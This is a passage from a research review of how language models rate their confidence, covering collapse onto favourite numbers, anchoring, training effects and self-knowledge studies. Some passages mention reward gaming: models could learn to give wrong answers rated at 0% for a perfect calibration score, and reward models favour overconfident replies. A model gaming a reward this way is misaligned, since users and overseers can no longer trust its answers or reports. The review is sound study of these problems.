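In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found a milder form of the problem in six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested the models on academic knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models could choose from 101 whole numbers but used only 15 to 28 of them. Each model's most common number made up between 35.6% and 68.4% of its ratings, and its three most common made up between 78.2% and 92.1%. The table shows the results for MMLU, the academic knowledge test.

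| Model | Favourite rating | Share of answers with that rating | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 40.8% | 89% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 66.1% | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 33.9% | 83% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 37.2% | 80% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 49.5% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 53.4% | 75% | 72% |

Answers given the model's most common rating were only 1 to 5 points more accurate than its answers overall. Someone who already knew the model's overall accuracy would therefore learn little from seeing that rating.

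The other ratings could still be informative, and Dai and Wang report AUROC values of 0.74 to 0.88, which suggest that they are. For Gemini, however, the reported figures are inconsistent. Across the three tests, it rated 68.4% of its answers at 100, and 79% of those were right, compared with 78% of all its answers. Even if its remaining ratings separated right from wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.6, yet the reported value is 0.79. This doesn't affect the counts of how often each number appeared, but it is a reason to be cautious about the paper's measures of how informative the ratings were.

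Dai and Wang also changed the scale, which helps show whether a model is expressing a degree of confidence or just writing a familiar number. On a scale where 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, a model that would normally say 50 should say 80, and its ratings should cover the same share of the new scale as of the old one. Instead, the models' ratings bunched near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4% of the usual scale but only 7.2% of the new one. For Qwen3-30B, the figure fell from 7.8% to 3.1%.

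Unusual ranges gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of each model's ratings were multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings were clearly outside the range. Even with random sampling at a temperature of 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the usual scale were still multiples of five.

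Dai and Wang suggest that models favour numbers that are common in their training text. They examined the token probabilities of two models at the point where each writes its rating. Among the most likely tokens, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability in one model and 94.1% in the other. This fits the suggestion but doesn't establish it, because it shows only that the preference for multiples of five exists in the probabilities as well as in the replies. A direct test would compare how often models give each number with how often that number occurs in the training text.

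Rounding is a smaller problem than collapse, because the multiples of five from 0 to 100 still give 21 levels of confidence. Dai and Wang compared five scales by how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers relative to the model's performance on the task, where 1 means no loss of information. A scale from 0 to 20, which also has 21 levels, did best. With this scale, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. If these gains are real, a better request can recover some of the signal. Cacioli tested small models with only one short numerical prompt, and allows that a richer one might produce useful ratings from them too.

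### An earlier answer or rating in the conversation

Collapse doesn't explain why a model's ratings might vary less within a conversation than between separate sessions, whereas anchoring would. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, looked for such an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, using three conditions:

- **Single question.** The model answered each question once in a fresh session.
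- **One conversation.** The model answered the question and then four follow-ups, such as a request for more detail or for its reasoning, which made five turns.
- **Separate sessions.** The model answered the same question five times, each time in a fresh session.

The follow-ups neither agreed nor disagreed with the model, so Harshavardhan attributes any drift to the model's own earlier replies. The separate sessions show how much ratings change by chance. Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise during a conversation. The table shows the changes from the first turn or session to the fifth, with confidence in percentage points.

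| Model | Change in confidence, one conversation | Change in confidence, separate sessions | Calibration error, one conversation | Calibration error, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 | −0.4 | 0.352 to 0.320 | 0.292 to 0.112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.331 to 0.333 | 0.327 to 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −0.6 | 0.355 to 0.629 | 0.354 to 0.144 |

Only Claude's confidence changed significantly within a conversation. Almost all of the change came from open-ended questions, on which its average confidence fell from about 87% to 78%, while GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6 points. On factual questions, average confidence did not change in any of the models, but it was already close to 100%, where an anchored model, a collapsed model and a model that knew the answers would all look the same.

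Gemini's results come closest to the pattern expected from anchoring. The change between its first and fifth ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4 points across questions within a conversation, compared with 2.0 points across separate sessions. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with 5.1 points within a conversation and 1.5 across sessions. Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model in the conversations, so one or two unusual answers could have produced either result.

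The calibration errors changed much more, but they are poor evidence of anchoring. Harshavardhan interprets the falling error across separate sessions as a natural improvement that conversation prevents. But a model carries nothing over between fresh sessions, so it can't have learned from them. Average confidence also changed by less than one point in these sessions, so most of the fall in error must come from the marks for correctness.

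The five open-ended questions, out of 15 in total, are a likely source of the problem because they have no single correct answer. If a scorer marked those five wrong and the other ten right while the model's confidence stayed near 100%, the calibration error would be about 5/15, or 0.33. All three models started close to this figure. The error also fluctuated within conversations. Gemini's went from 0.331 to 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333 over the five turns, although Harshavardhan describes it as flat.

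The paper is also unclear about how it collected the ratings. It says they came from a follow-up about what the model was most and least confident about. Each conversation contained that follow-up only once, so it could not have supplied both a first and a fifth rating.

Even with more questions and better scoring, this design would not isolate the effect of anchoring, because the model has to give reasons and explanations in the follow-ups. A model that explains its answer may find a mistake, and then it should lower its confidence. A cleaner design would keep the evidence the same and change only whether the model's earlier reply is in its context.

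In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was the latitude of a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in one version and replaced it with "xx" in another. The prompt also mentioned advice from another model, but the neutral condition replaced that advice with "xx" too, so the model had no new information about the city in either version.

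When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's average final confidence in it differed from its average initial confidence by only 0.001. When the answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was too high by 0.21 and it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

To check whether Gemma was copying its earlier answer without rereading the question, the researchers gave it an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers only 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying, at least on a task this easy.

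When the researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the effect vanished. Gemma changed its initial answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden. This also counts against the idea that the model was right to treat the visible answer as evidence, since an answer from a similar model should then have influenced it too. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues conclude that the model favours consistency with its own choices and is not simply anchored to any earlier response.

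This experiment separates the effect of an earlier answer from the effect of new evidence, but it doesn't test the effect of an earlier self-rating. The model saw its earlier answer without a confidence rating, and the researchers computed its confidence from token probabilities. To test whether a rating acts as an anchor, they could keep the question and answer fixed and insert a randomly chosen earlier rating, such as 60 or 95.

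The same experiments show that confidence can be steady under neutral conditions and still drop sharply when someone disagrees. Bayes's rule gives the correct size of the drop. If the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Gemma lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount when its first answer was hidden. In this example, a reduction of that size would leave its confidence at about 0.37. Its increases after supporting advice were only slightly too large, at 1.1 times the correct amount. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 0.77. Across all levels of accuracy, it switched after opposing advice in 85.0% of cases when its answer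 was hidden, but only 39.2% when it was visible.

Committing to an answer may affect a model's ratings even when the conversation contains no earlier rating. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later step, which the first prompts didn't mention, each model chose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

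This difference alone doesn't show that the ratings measure something other than correctness. If a model withheld every answer rated below some threshold, its ratings would predict its choices very well, even if they were only rough estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the rest of the rating still predicted whether the model withheld its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was correct, with a median of 0.49.

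Kumaran concludes that a rating mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. This readiness could produce similar ratings in every session where the model gives the same answer, so removing earlier ratings from the conversation would not rule out this explanation. The full ratings still separated right from wrong answers better than chance, and Kumaran doesn't claim that they contain no information about correctness.

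### How training could produce a fixed answer

Several studies show that training a text predictor to be an assistant can affect how it expresses confidence, but they don't show that this training caused the collapse in the models above.

One possible cause is preference training. People compare pairs of replies, a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers attached high or low confidence scores to identical replies. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, whether the reply was good or bad.

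*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a related bias in wording. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The human raters did not particularly prefer certainty, but they tended to reject doubt. Models with preference training used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while those without it did the opposite.

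A bias of this kind could lead to a constant rating. If a higher rating always earns more reward, whether or not the answer is right, the best strategy is to say 100% every time. A reward based on squared error works differently. For a model that has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, p, so the model has to tell easy questions from hard ones to do well. Other reasonable-looking rewards can remove most differences between ratings. Suppose the model gains c points for a right answer and loses c points for a wrong one. Its expected reward is (2p − 1)c, so it does best by saying 100% when it is more likely to be right and 0% when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that is usually right would then say 100% to almost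 everything.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained models to improve both their accuracy and the calibration of their stated confidence. Depending on the reward, the models became relatively overconfident or underconfident. Poorly designed rewards also reduced accuracy, mainly on harder questions. This could happen if a model learns to give wrong answers and rate them at 0%, which earns a perfect calibration score.

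To show that preference training causes collapse, researchers would need to compare the same model's ratings before and after that training. This is difficult because the earlier version may not give ratings at all, since the same training may also teach the model to give them. Cacioli had to drop one planned hypothesis because the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had only learned to predict text, didn't state its confidence.

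Another possible cause is training a model on its own correct solutions. In the STaR method, a model attempts many problems, and researchers train it only on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeat the process. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EpiCaR* that such a model never learns what failure looks like, so it becomes overconfident and loses its ability to represent uncertainty.

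Their results give this argument only partial support. Their measure of confidence works like P(True), with "yes" and "no" as the options. After STaR, AUROC on mathematics problems fell in two of the six models and rose in four, while calibration error rose in three and fell in three. The calibration error of Qwen3-4B nearly tripled, from 0.093 to 0.273, but its confidence separated right from wrong solutions better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.676 to 0.765. This improvement would not be expected if its confidence had collapsed.

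The evidence for their alternative method is clearer. Yeom and colleagues also trained each model to answer "no" when it judged one of its own wrong solutions. All six models then had a higher AUROC than after STaR, on both the original set of mathematics problems and a different one. Calibration did not always improve. On the original set, Qwen3-1.7B's calibration error was 0.297 after this training, compared with 0.124 after STaR. Examples of failure therefore seem to help models recognize their errors. But neither AUROC nor calibration error measures how widely ratings are spread, so the idea that a lack of such examples makes ratings converge on one value remains a conjecture.

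Training might also change what a model reports while leaving its internal information intact. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which probes of a model's activations reached AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where its stated confidence was close to chance. This doesn't make the stated ratings more informative, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it writes a rating, but it does suggest that further training could improve them. The paper describes an attempt to do this by training Gemma 3 4B to base its stated confidence on the agreement among its repeated answers. The preregistered version failed, and only a later, unplanned version had some success.

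## The view that ratings follow general question difficulty

A third explanation for steady self-ratings is that they reflect how hard a question looks. Any language model can predict from the wording that a question about the capital of France is easier than one about the runner-up in a minor local election. The wording doesn't change between sessions, so ratings based on it would stay nearly the same. They would also predict which answers are right, because models tend to fail on the same questions. But they would contain no information about the particular model that gives them.

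Ratings that follow general question difficulty vary between questions, unlike collapsed ratings, and don't depend on an earlier rating in the conversation, unlike anchored ones. They are much harder to distinguish from self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 65, both are wrong on 15, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on the other 10. Suppose also that both models give ratings of 90% on the questions they both get right, 10% on those they both get wrong, and 50% on the 20 where they differ. These identical ratings separate each model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97. On the 20 questions where the models differ, the AUROC is 0.5 for each.

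A high AUROC therefore can't show that a model knows anything about itself. A better test is whether a model's ratings predict its successes better than other models' ratings do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same principle to reports of other internal states: a model with special access to its own state should report on it better than another model with the same outside information.

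The comparison has to run in both directions, because one model may simply be a better judge of every model's answers. With two models, the measure is

self-advantage = ½ (A on A + B on B) − ½ (A on B + B on A)

where "A on B" is how well A's ratings predict B's successes. If A is the better judge, this raises "A on A" and "A on B" equally, so it cancels out.

### One scale with different thresholds

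In *LLM Metacognition*, a team at the company Pareto looked for a shared sense of difficulty in 19 frontier models. The team used SQuAD, a set of questions that each come with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They removed the passages, so the models had to answer from memory. They also asked each model whether it thought it could answer correctly, with its reasoning first and then a yes or no.

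The models' predictions had F1 scores between about 0.6 and 0.8. F1 averages the share of "yes" predictions that were right and the share of correct answers that the model had predicted. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that gets half the questions right would score 0.67 by predicting "yes" every time.

The team then compared the models with each other. Some, such as GPT, answered yes more readily than others, such as Claude. If these differences in confidence reflected ability, a model with accuracy 10 percentage points higher should answer yes about 10 points more often. The fitted slope was 0.097, or about one point more often, and was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.5). Nineteen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but in this sample a model's average confidence was almost unrelated to its average accuracy.

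Jackson and colleagues found similar differences with their self-efficacy questionnaire, on which total scores can range from 10 to 40. All ten models correctly answered three mathematics questions before filling it in, yet their scores ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. Grok 4 also scored 31 after a summarization task on which it missed important details. Qwen3-30B scored 10 without a prior task and 30 after the mathematics questions.

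The models' explanations suggest a reason. Some items concern effort or coping, and Qwen3-30B rejected "effort" as a concept that doesn't apply to it, while GPT-5 accepted it. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect a style of communication, but their evidence about performance is limited. Every model had a perfect score on two of the three tasks, so questionnaire scores could be compared only with differences in the summaries, and there were just three of those. The questionnaire supports the idea that models differ in their general level of expressed confidence for reasons unrelated to ability, but it can't show that ratings follow question difficulty because it doesn't cover particular questions.

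A model's overall confidence could be arbitrary even if its ratings distinguish the questions it is more likely to get right. The Pareto team therefore used tetrachoric correlation to compare which questions the models answered yes to. This method assumes that a model has a hidden, normally distributed score for each question and answers yes when the score passes that model's own threshold. It estimates the correlation between two models' hidden scores from how often each answers yes and how often both do.

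A single factor explained 55% of the variance in these correlations. The team interprets this factor as a shared scale of difficulty on which each model sets its own threshold. A second factor explained another 30%. It varied with how often each model said yes, and the method gives unstable estimates for models that say yes or no to nearly everything, so this factor may not be evidence that the models also use other information.

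To check this, the team shuffled each model's answers across the questions, which preserved how often the model said yes but removed any agreement about particular questions. The second factor still explained about 25% of the variance, so most of it is probably an artifact. One figure caption gives about 2% for the leading factor in the shuffled data, but this must be an error if it refers to the same kind of analysis, because the largest of 19 factors always explains at least a nineteenth of the variance, or about 5%.

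The shared factor could also arise because all 19 models know roughly the same facts. Their ratings would then agree even if each model reported its own knowledge perfectly. Ruling this out would require showing either that the models' ratings agree more than their actual successes do, or that the ratings are inaccurate on questions where the models' successes differ. The factor analysis uses only the ratings, so it can't show either.

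The team also tried to reproduce the shared factor inside one model, Mistral-7B, which was not among the 19. They steered its activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma, to make it answer yes more or less often. For each of the 19 models, they found the amount of steering that brought Mistral's answers closest to that model's. This amount closely tracked the model's threshold (R² = 0.78), and the two models' answers then agreed about 80% of the time.

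The relationship with the threshold is expected, because any intervention that makes yes more likely can be adjusted to match another model's share of yes answers. The 80% agreement is more relevant because it depends on which questions get a yes, but it has to be compared with chance. Two models that each answer yes to 80% of questions would agree on 68% of them by chance, and two that each answer yes to 90% would agree on 82%. The steering experiment therefore shows that adjusting one threshold can reproduce the differences between models fairly well, but the models' ratings may still have different causes. The team leaves open whether the shared factor comes from similar training data, similar training methods or a tendency of large models to develop similar representations.

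### Questions about "you" and about AI in general

If a model's rating comes from general knowledge, asking it about AI models in general should work as well as asking it about itself. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in *Strangers to Themselves*, mostly on behavior. For each school or university subject, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements. They also asked each question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you".

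The table shows the average correlations. The last column uses the average of what the other models predicted about themselves.

| Information in the prompt | Question about "you" | Question about AI in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, all nine evaluations | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions, all nine evaluations | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
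| Exact test questions, factual knowledge only | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The exact test questions helped, but asking about the model itself did not. In this table, averaging the other models' predictions gives them an unfair advantage because it removes some random error. When Blandfort and Pawar compared models one at a time, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, a difference of only 0.02.

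The models' predictions about themselves were stable, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, but they had little to do with what the models did. Unstable predictions therefore do not explain the weak results.

Some of these predictions were steady because the model gave the same value every time. In an additional experiment with six of the smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar gave only a description of each situation and changed only the subject of the final question. When they asked about "you", 29% of the sets of predictions (one set per model and evaluation) had the same value throughout, compared with 12% when they asked about a typical AI assistant. The share of individual answers that were exactly zero was 72% for "you" and 49% for a typical assistant. Many of the questions concern bad behavior, and models often flatly denied it when asked "would you", but estimated a frequency when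 asked the general question. The same model can thus show both response collapse and generic knowledge, depending on whom the question is about.

Only one of the nine evaluations measures factual knowledge, using accuracy in each subject of MMLU. The models' predictions about themselves were no better there than their general predictions, but this is weak evidence against self-knowledge because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. A model's own accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would have had little opportunity to show it. Models differed much more in some of the other evaluations, such as how often they broke an airline's rules while acting as its booking agent, so the failure to find self-knowledge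 is stronger evidence about behavior than about factual knowledge.

### Predicting which answers are right

Two groups have applied the test to correctness on individual questions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which MMLU questions each would get right. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knows more of the answers. When the predictor saw only the question, this advantage disappeared. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

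Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness, but comparing accuracy could easily miss a small advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a right answer would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions. The two accuracy figures therefore can't show whether Llama or Qwen could tell easy questions from hard ones.

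Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for information that may be present in models but absent from their outputs. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations as input, to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's. On the full sets of questions, probes of other models mostly did as well as probes of the model itself.

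The researchers suspected this was because the models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If model B usually succeeds where model A does, signs that B knows the answer also predict A's success. The researchers therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

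On these questions, a model's own probe had an advantage for facts but not for mathematics. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from what each model retrieves from memory. It was also small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on trivia questions, averaged over layers, when the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to the comparison. Judging from the reported figures, even the models' own probes reached AUROC values of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the trivia questions.

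The design also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. That probe has learned to use signs that B knows the answer, which are misleading about A whenever the two models' results differ. The gap could therefore come from B's information about itself as well as from A's. Either way, at least one model must contain information specific to itself, which general question difficulty can't explain. But this result, like the small difference in P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues found between two specially trained models, doesn't show that an ordinary stated rating contains such information.

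### Models trained to predict themselves

The best-known evidence that models can have information about themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Models were asked to predict, without reasoning first, properties of answers they had not yet given, such as the second character or whether the answer would be the more wealth-seeking of two options. Binder and colleagues then gave each model the original prompt in a separate session and checked the prediction against its answer.

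Without special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of task absent from the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%.

They also trained each model on the other's behavior, with the same number of examples. GPT-4o then predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model was better at predicting itself, and the self-advantage from the formula above is about 15 percentage points. More training examples hardly helped GPT-4o predict Llama, as its accuracy leveled off at 35.2%.

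In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. This counts against the idea that it had simply memorized facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model makes such predictions by internally simulating its answer and then reading off the relevant property. That would explain why another model can't do it as well, but simulating an answer wouldn't reveal whether it is right. A model that consistently gives a wrong answer could predict that answer perfectly. The ability was also narrow, as the trained models failed to predict properties that depend on a long reply, such as the name of a story's main character, and did not consistently improve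 on other tests of self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar later used the same kind of training on four newer models, and all four became better at predicting properties of their own answers. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6%. This confirms that the training works, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison with a second model. The training had almost no effect on how well the models described their general behavior. For Llama, the correlation between self-reports and measured behavior went from 0.18 to 0.19.

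Other researchers have looked for a self-advantage in models without this training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' stated judgments about sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences, and finds no clear evidence of introspection about grammar. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments did not follow its own probabilities any better than other models' judgments did.

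The choice of comparison model matters too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to Binder and colleagues' interpretation: models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself, so a model could have an advantage in predicting itself without any special access. A stricter test would also include much simpler predictors, since *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a linear classifier using only the input embeddings (the numbers that encode the words of a prompt) matched the models' own performance in the tests it examined.

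The objection about similarity weakens claims about introspection more than it weakens the claim that self-ratings are useful. If a rating fits one model and its close relatives better than it fits other models, it still reflects more than general question difficulty. This has not been demonstrated for ordinary stated confidence on factual questions, where the evidence for a self-advantage is weakest.

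### Uses of a shared signal

A rating that reflects only general difficulty can still help someone decide which answers to check. In the example of models A and B, the shared ratings would identify most of A's errors even though they contain no information specific to A. The Pareto team found that the shared signal predicts correct answers better than chance, and suggested that a small classifier could supply it with less compute than a large model.

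Xiao and colleagues built a stronger predictor of this kind by training Qwen3-8B on records of which answers eight models had got right and wrong. It separated Llama 3 70B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). The predictor sees the answer as well as the question, so it also uses its own knowledge of the subject. Information about individual models helped too, though it came from their past results and not from their self-ratings. In a version that saw only the chosen option and not the full reply, removing the model's name lowered the predictor's accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%.

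The Pareto team warns that ratings based on shared difficulty will fail on unfamiliar, high-stakes questions, where users most need a reliable rating. This is plausible, but the team tested only recall of Wikipedia facts, and the models' different thresholds could entirely explain the weak relationship between average confidence and average accuracy.

A clearer limitation is that if two models give a question the same rating because it looks equally hard to both, the rating can't help anyone choose between them. Supporters of the difficulty view can therefore accept that self-ratings help find likely errors but deny that the ratings measure what a particular model knows.

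## Whether steadier ratings are better ratings

If a model's self-ratings vary less from one round to the next, it is tempting to conclude that the model has become surer of what it knows. Whether that is right depends on which variation has shrunk. A model can give one question different ratings on different occasions, and it can give different questions different ratings. When a researcher asks every question equally often, the two kinds of variation add up exactly:

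total variance = average variance within items + variance between item averages

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first term is the variance of each question's repeated ratings, averaged over all the questions, and the second is the variance of the questions' average ratings.

If a model becomes surer which questions it can answer, its repeated ratings of each question should move closer together, reducing the variance within items. Its ratings of questions it can answer should also move away from its ratings of those it can't, which should normally increase the variance between items. Total variance can therefore rise or fall, so a fall is not in itself a sign of better self-knowledge.

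### Three raters and ten questions

Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions, getting five right and five wrong. At first, two of the models give ratings that average 65 on the questions they answer correctly and 45 on the others. Their repeated ratings of any one question have a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. Both averages are 10 points from the overall mean of 55, so the variance between questions is 100.

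Over several rounds, one of these two models, the tracking rater, works out which answers it knows and settles on ratings of 90 for those and 20 for the rest. The other, the anchored rater, answers all ten questions in one long conversation, and its ratings drift towards an 85 it gave early on until it rates every answer at 85. The third model, a collapsed rater, always rates its answers at 95.

| Rater | Variance within items | Variance between items | Total variance | AUROC |
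|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and anchored, first round | 400 | 100 | 500 | about 0.76 |
| Tracking, settled | 0 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 1 |
| Anchored, settled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Collapsed, every round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The tracking rater's total variance more than doubles, although its repeated ratings become identical. All three settled raters are equally good by repeat variance, but only one of them can help a user find the wrong answers.

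Some models give nearly the same confidence rating to every item. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to pick out an answer by a teenage author and stated their confidence. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The paper interprets such ratings as carrying almost no information about individual items. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 7.0, but their correlation with correctness was only 0.119, which corresponds to about 1.4% of the variance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

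Ratings must therefore differ between questions to track knowledge, but the differences can come from something other than knowledge. Kumaran's experiments included seven combinations of model and question set where the numerical ratings varied enough to analyse. In these, the model's later decision to give or withhold its answer accounted for 4% to 43% of the variance in ratings, and correctness accounted for 0% to 6%, each after controlling for the other. For the settled tracking rater in the example, correctness would account for all of the variance.

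The example leaves out the case where uniform ratings are appropriate. Suppose a model studies the material, learns all ten answers, and then rates every one of them at 95. Its ratings should be uniform, because it now knows all the answers equally well. Their variance within and between items is zero, like the collapsed rater's, and no statistic computed from the ratings alone can distinguish the two models, because their ratings are identical.

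A model that has learned the answers and one whose ratings have collapsed can both rate every answer 95, but their calibration errors differ. The first model is right every time, so its calibration error is 0.05, while the second is right half the time and has an error of 0.45. AUROC is undefined for the first model because it has no wrong answers. A researcher could add harder questions until that model gets some wrong. If its ratings drop on those questions, they were not simply fixed at 95.

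### What partial anchoring looks like

The anchored rater in the table ends up at exactly 85, but the effect of a weaker anchor is less obvious. If an earlier 85 has a weight of 0.8 in the anchoring formula, the variance within items falls from 400 to 16 and the variance between items from 100 to 4. The AUROC stays at about 0.76 because the order of the ratings doesn't change.

In practice the model would probably lose some information as well. The average ratings for known and unknown questions are now 81 and 77. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that several model families favour round numbers, and a model that does so would often give both kinds of question the same rating.

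Anchoring can also produce figures that look like those of a tracking rater. Suppose the researcher holds a separate conversation about each question, and the model repeats its first rating throughout. The variance within items is then zero. Each question's average keeps the large random error in its first rating, so the variance between items rises from 100 to a little under 500. The intraclass correlation is 1, but the AUROC is still about 0.76 because the repeated ratings add no information about whether the answers are correct.

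### Controls for anchoring and collapse

Researchers can keep an anchored model from copying its earlier rating by repeating each question in a fresh context, as Harshavardhan did. The model's random error then appears as variance between its ratings of the same item. But a collapsed rater, which gives nearly every item the same rating, will still look consistent, so researchers need other controls as well.

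One is the planted earlier rating suggested above, with a low number in a random half of the trials and a high one in the rest. The strength of the anchor is then

anchoring index = (average rating after high anchor − average rating after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the planted number has no effect on the rating, and an index of 1 means that the rating moves as far as the planted number does. If ratings average 50 after a planted 20 and 80 after a planted 95, the index is 30/75, or 0.4.

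The choice of questions can decide whether a model appears susceptible to anchoring. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, anchors before asking it to estimate quantities. The anchoring index was zero for real quantities that the model knew. For invented ones, such as figures about made-up commodities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, compared with about 0.49 in research on people. A test that used only familiar facts would have missed the effect.

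Bose also points out that the model may have been right to follow the anchor when it had no other information. The same could apply to self-ratings, since a model that finds an earlier rating in the conversation has some reason to trust it. Telling the model that the number was drawn at random would remove that reason, and any influence the number still had would be a bias.

Resistance to an anchor also does not prove that a model knows the answer. Owusu and Feldman found in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while accurate models follow them when their confidence is low. A planted anchor therefore tests how firmly a model holds its judgement, and researchers must check separately whether that judgement is right.

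Another control is to include questions that the model can't possibly answer, such as questions about people or places the researcher has invented. The right self-rating is then close to zero. The questions should look ordinary, because a model might otherwise give low ratings just because the names seem strange. The three raters should respond to these controls as follows:

| Control | Tracking rater | Anchored rater | Collapsed rater |
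|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats in fresh sessions | Still 90 and 20 | Back to about 65 and 45, with wide scatter | Still 95 |
| Planted rating of 20 or 95 | Little change | Follows the planted number | Still 95 |
| Questions with no answer | Low ratings | Close to the anchor | Still 95 |

A model whose ratings follow general question difficulty could respond much like the tracking rater. Telling the two apart requires comparing the model's ratings with those of other models, as described in the previous section.

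### A test with 880 raters

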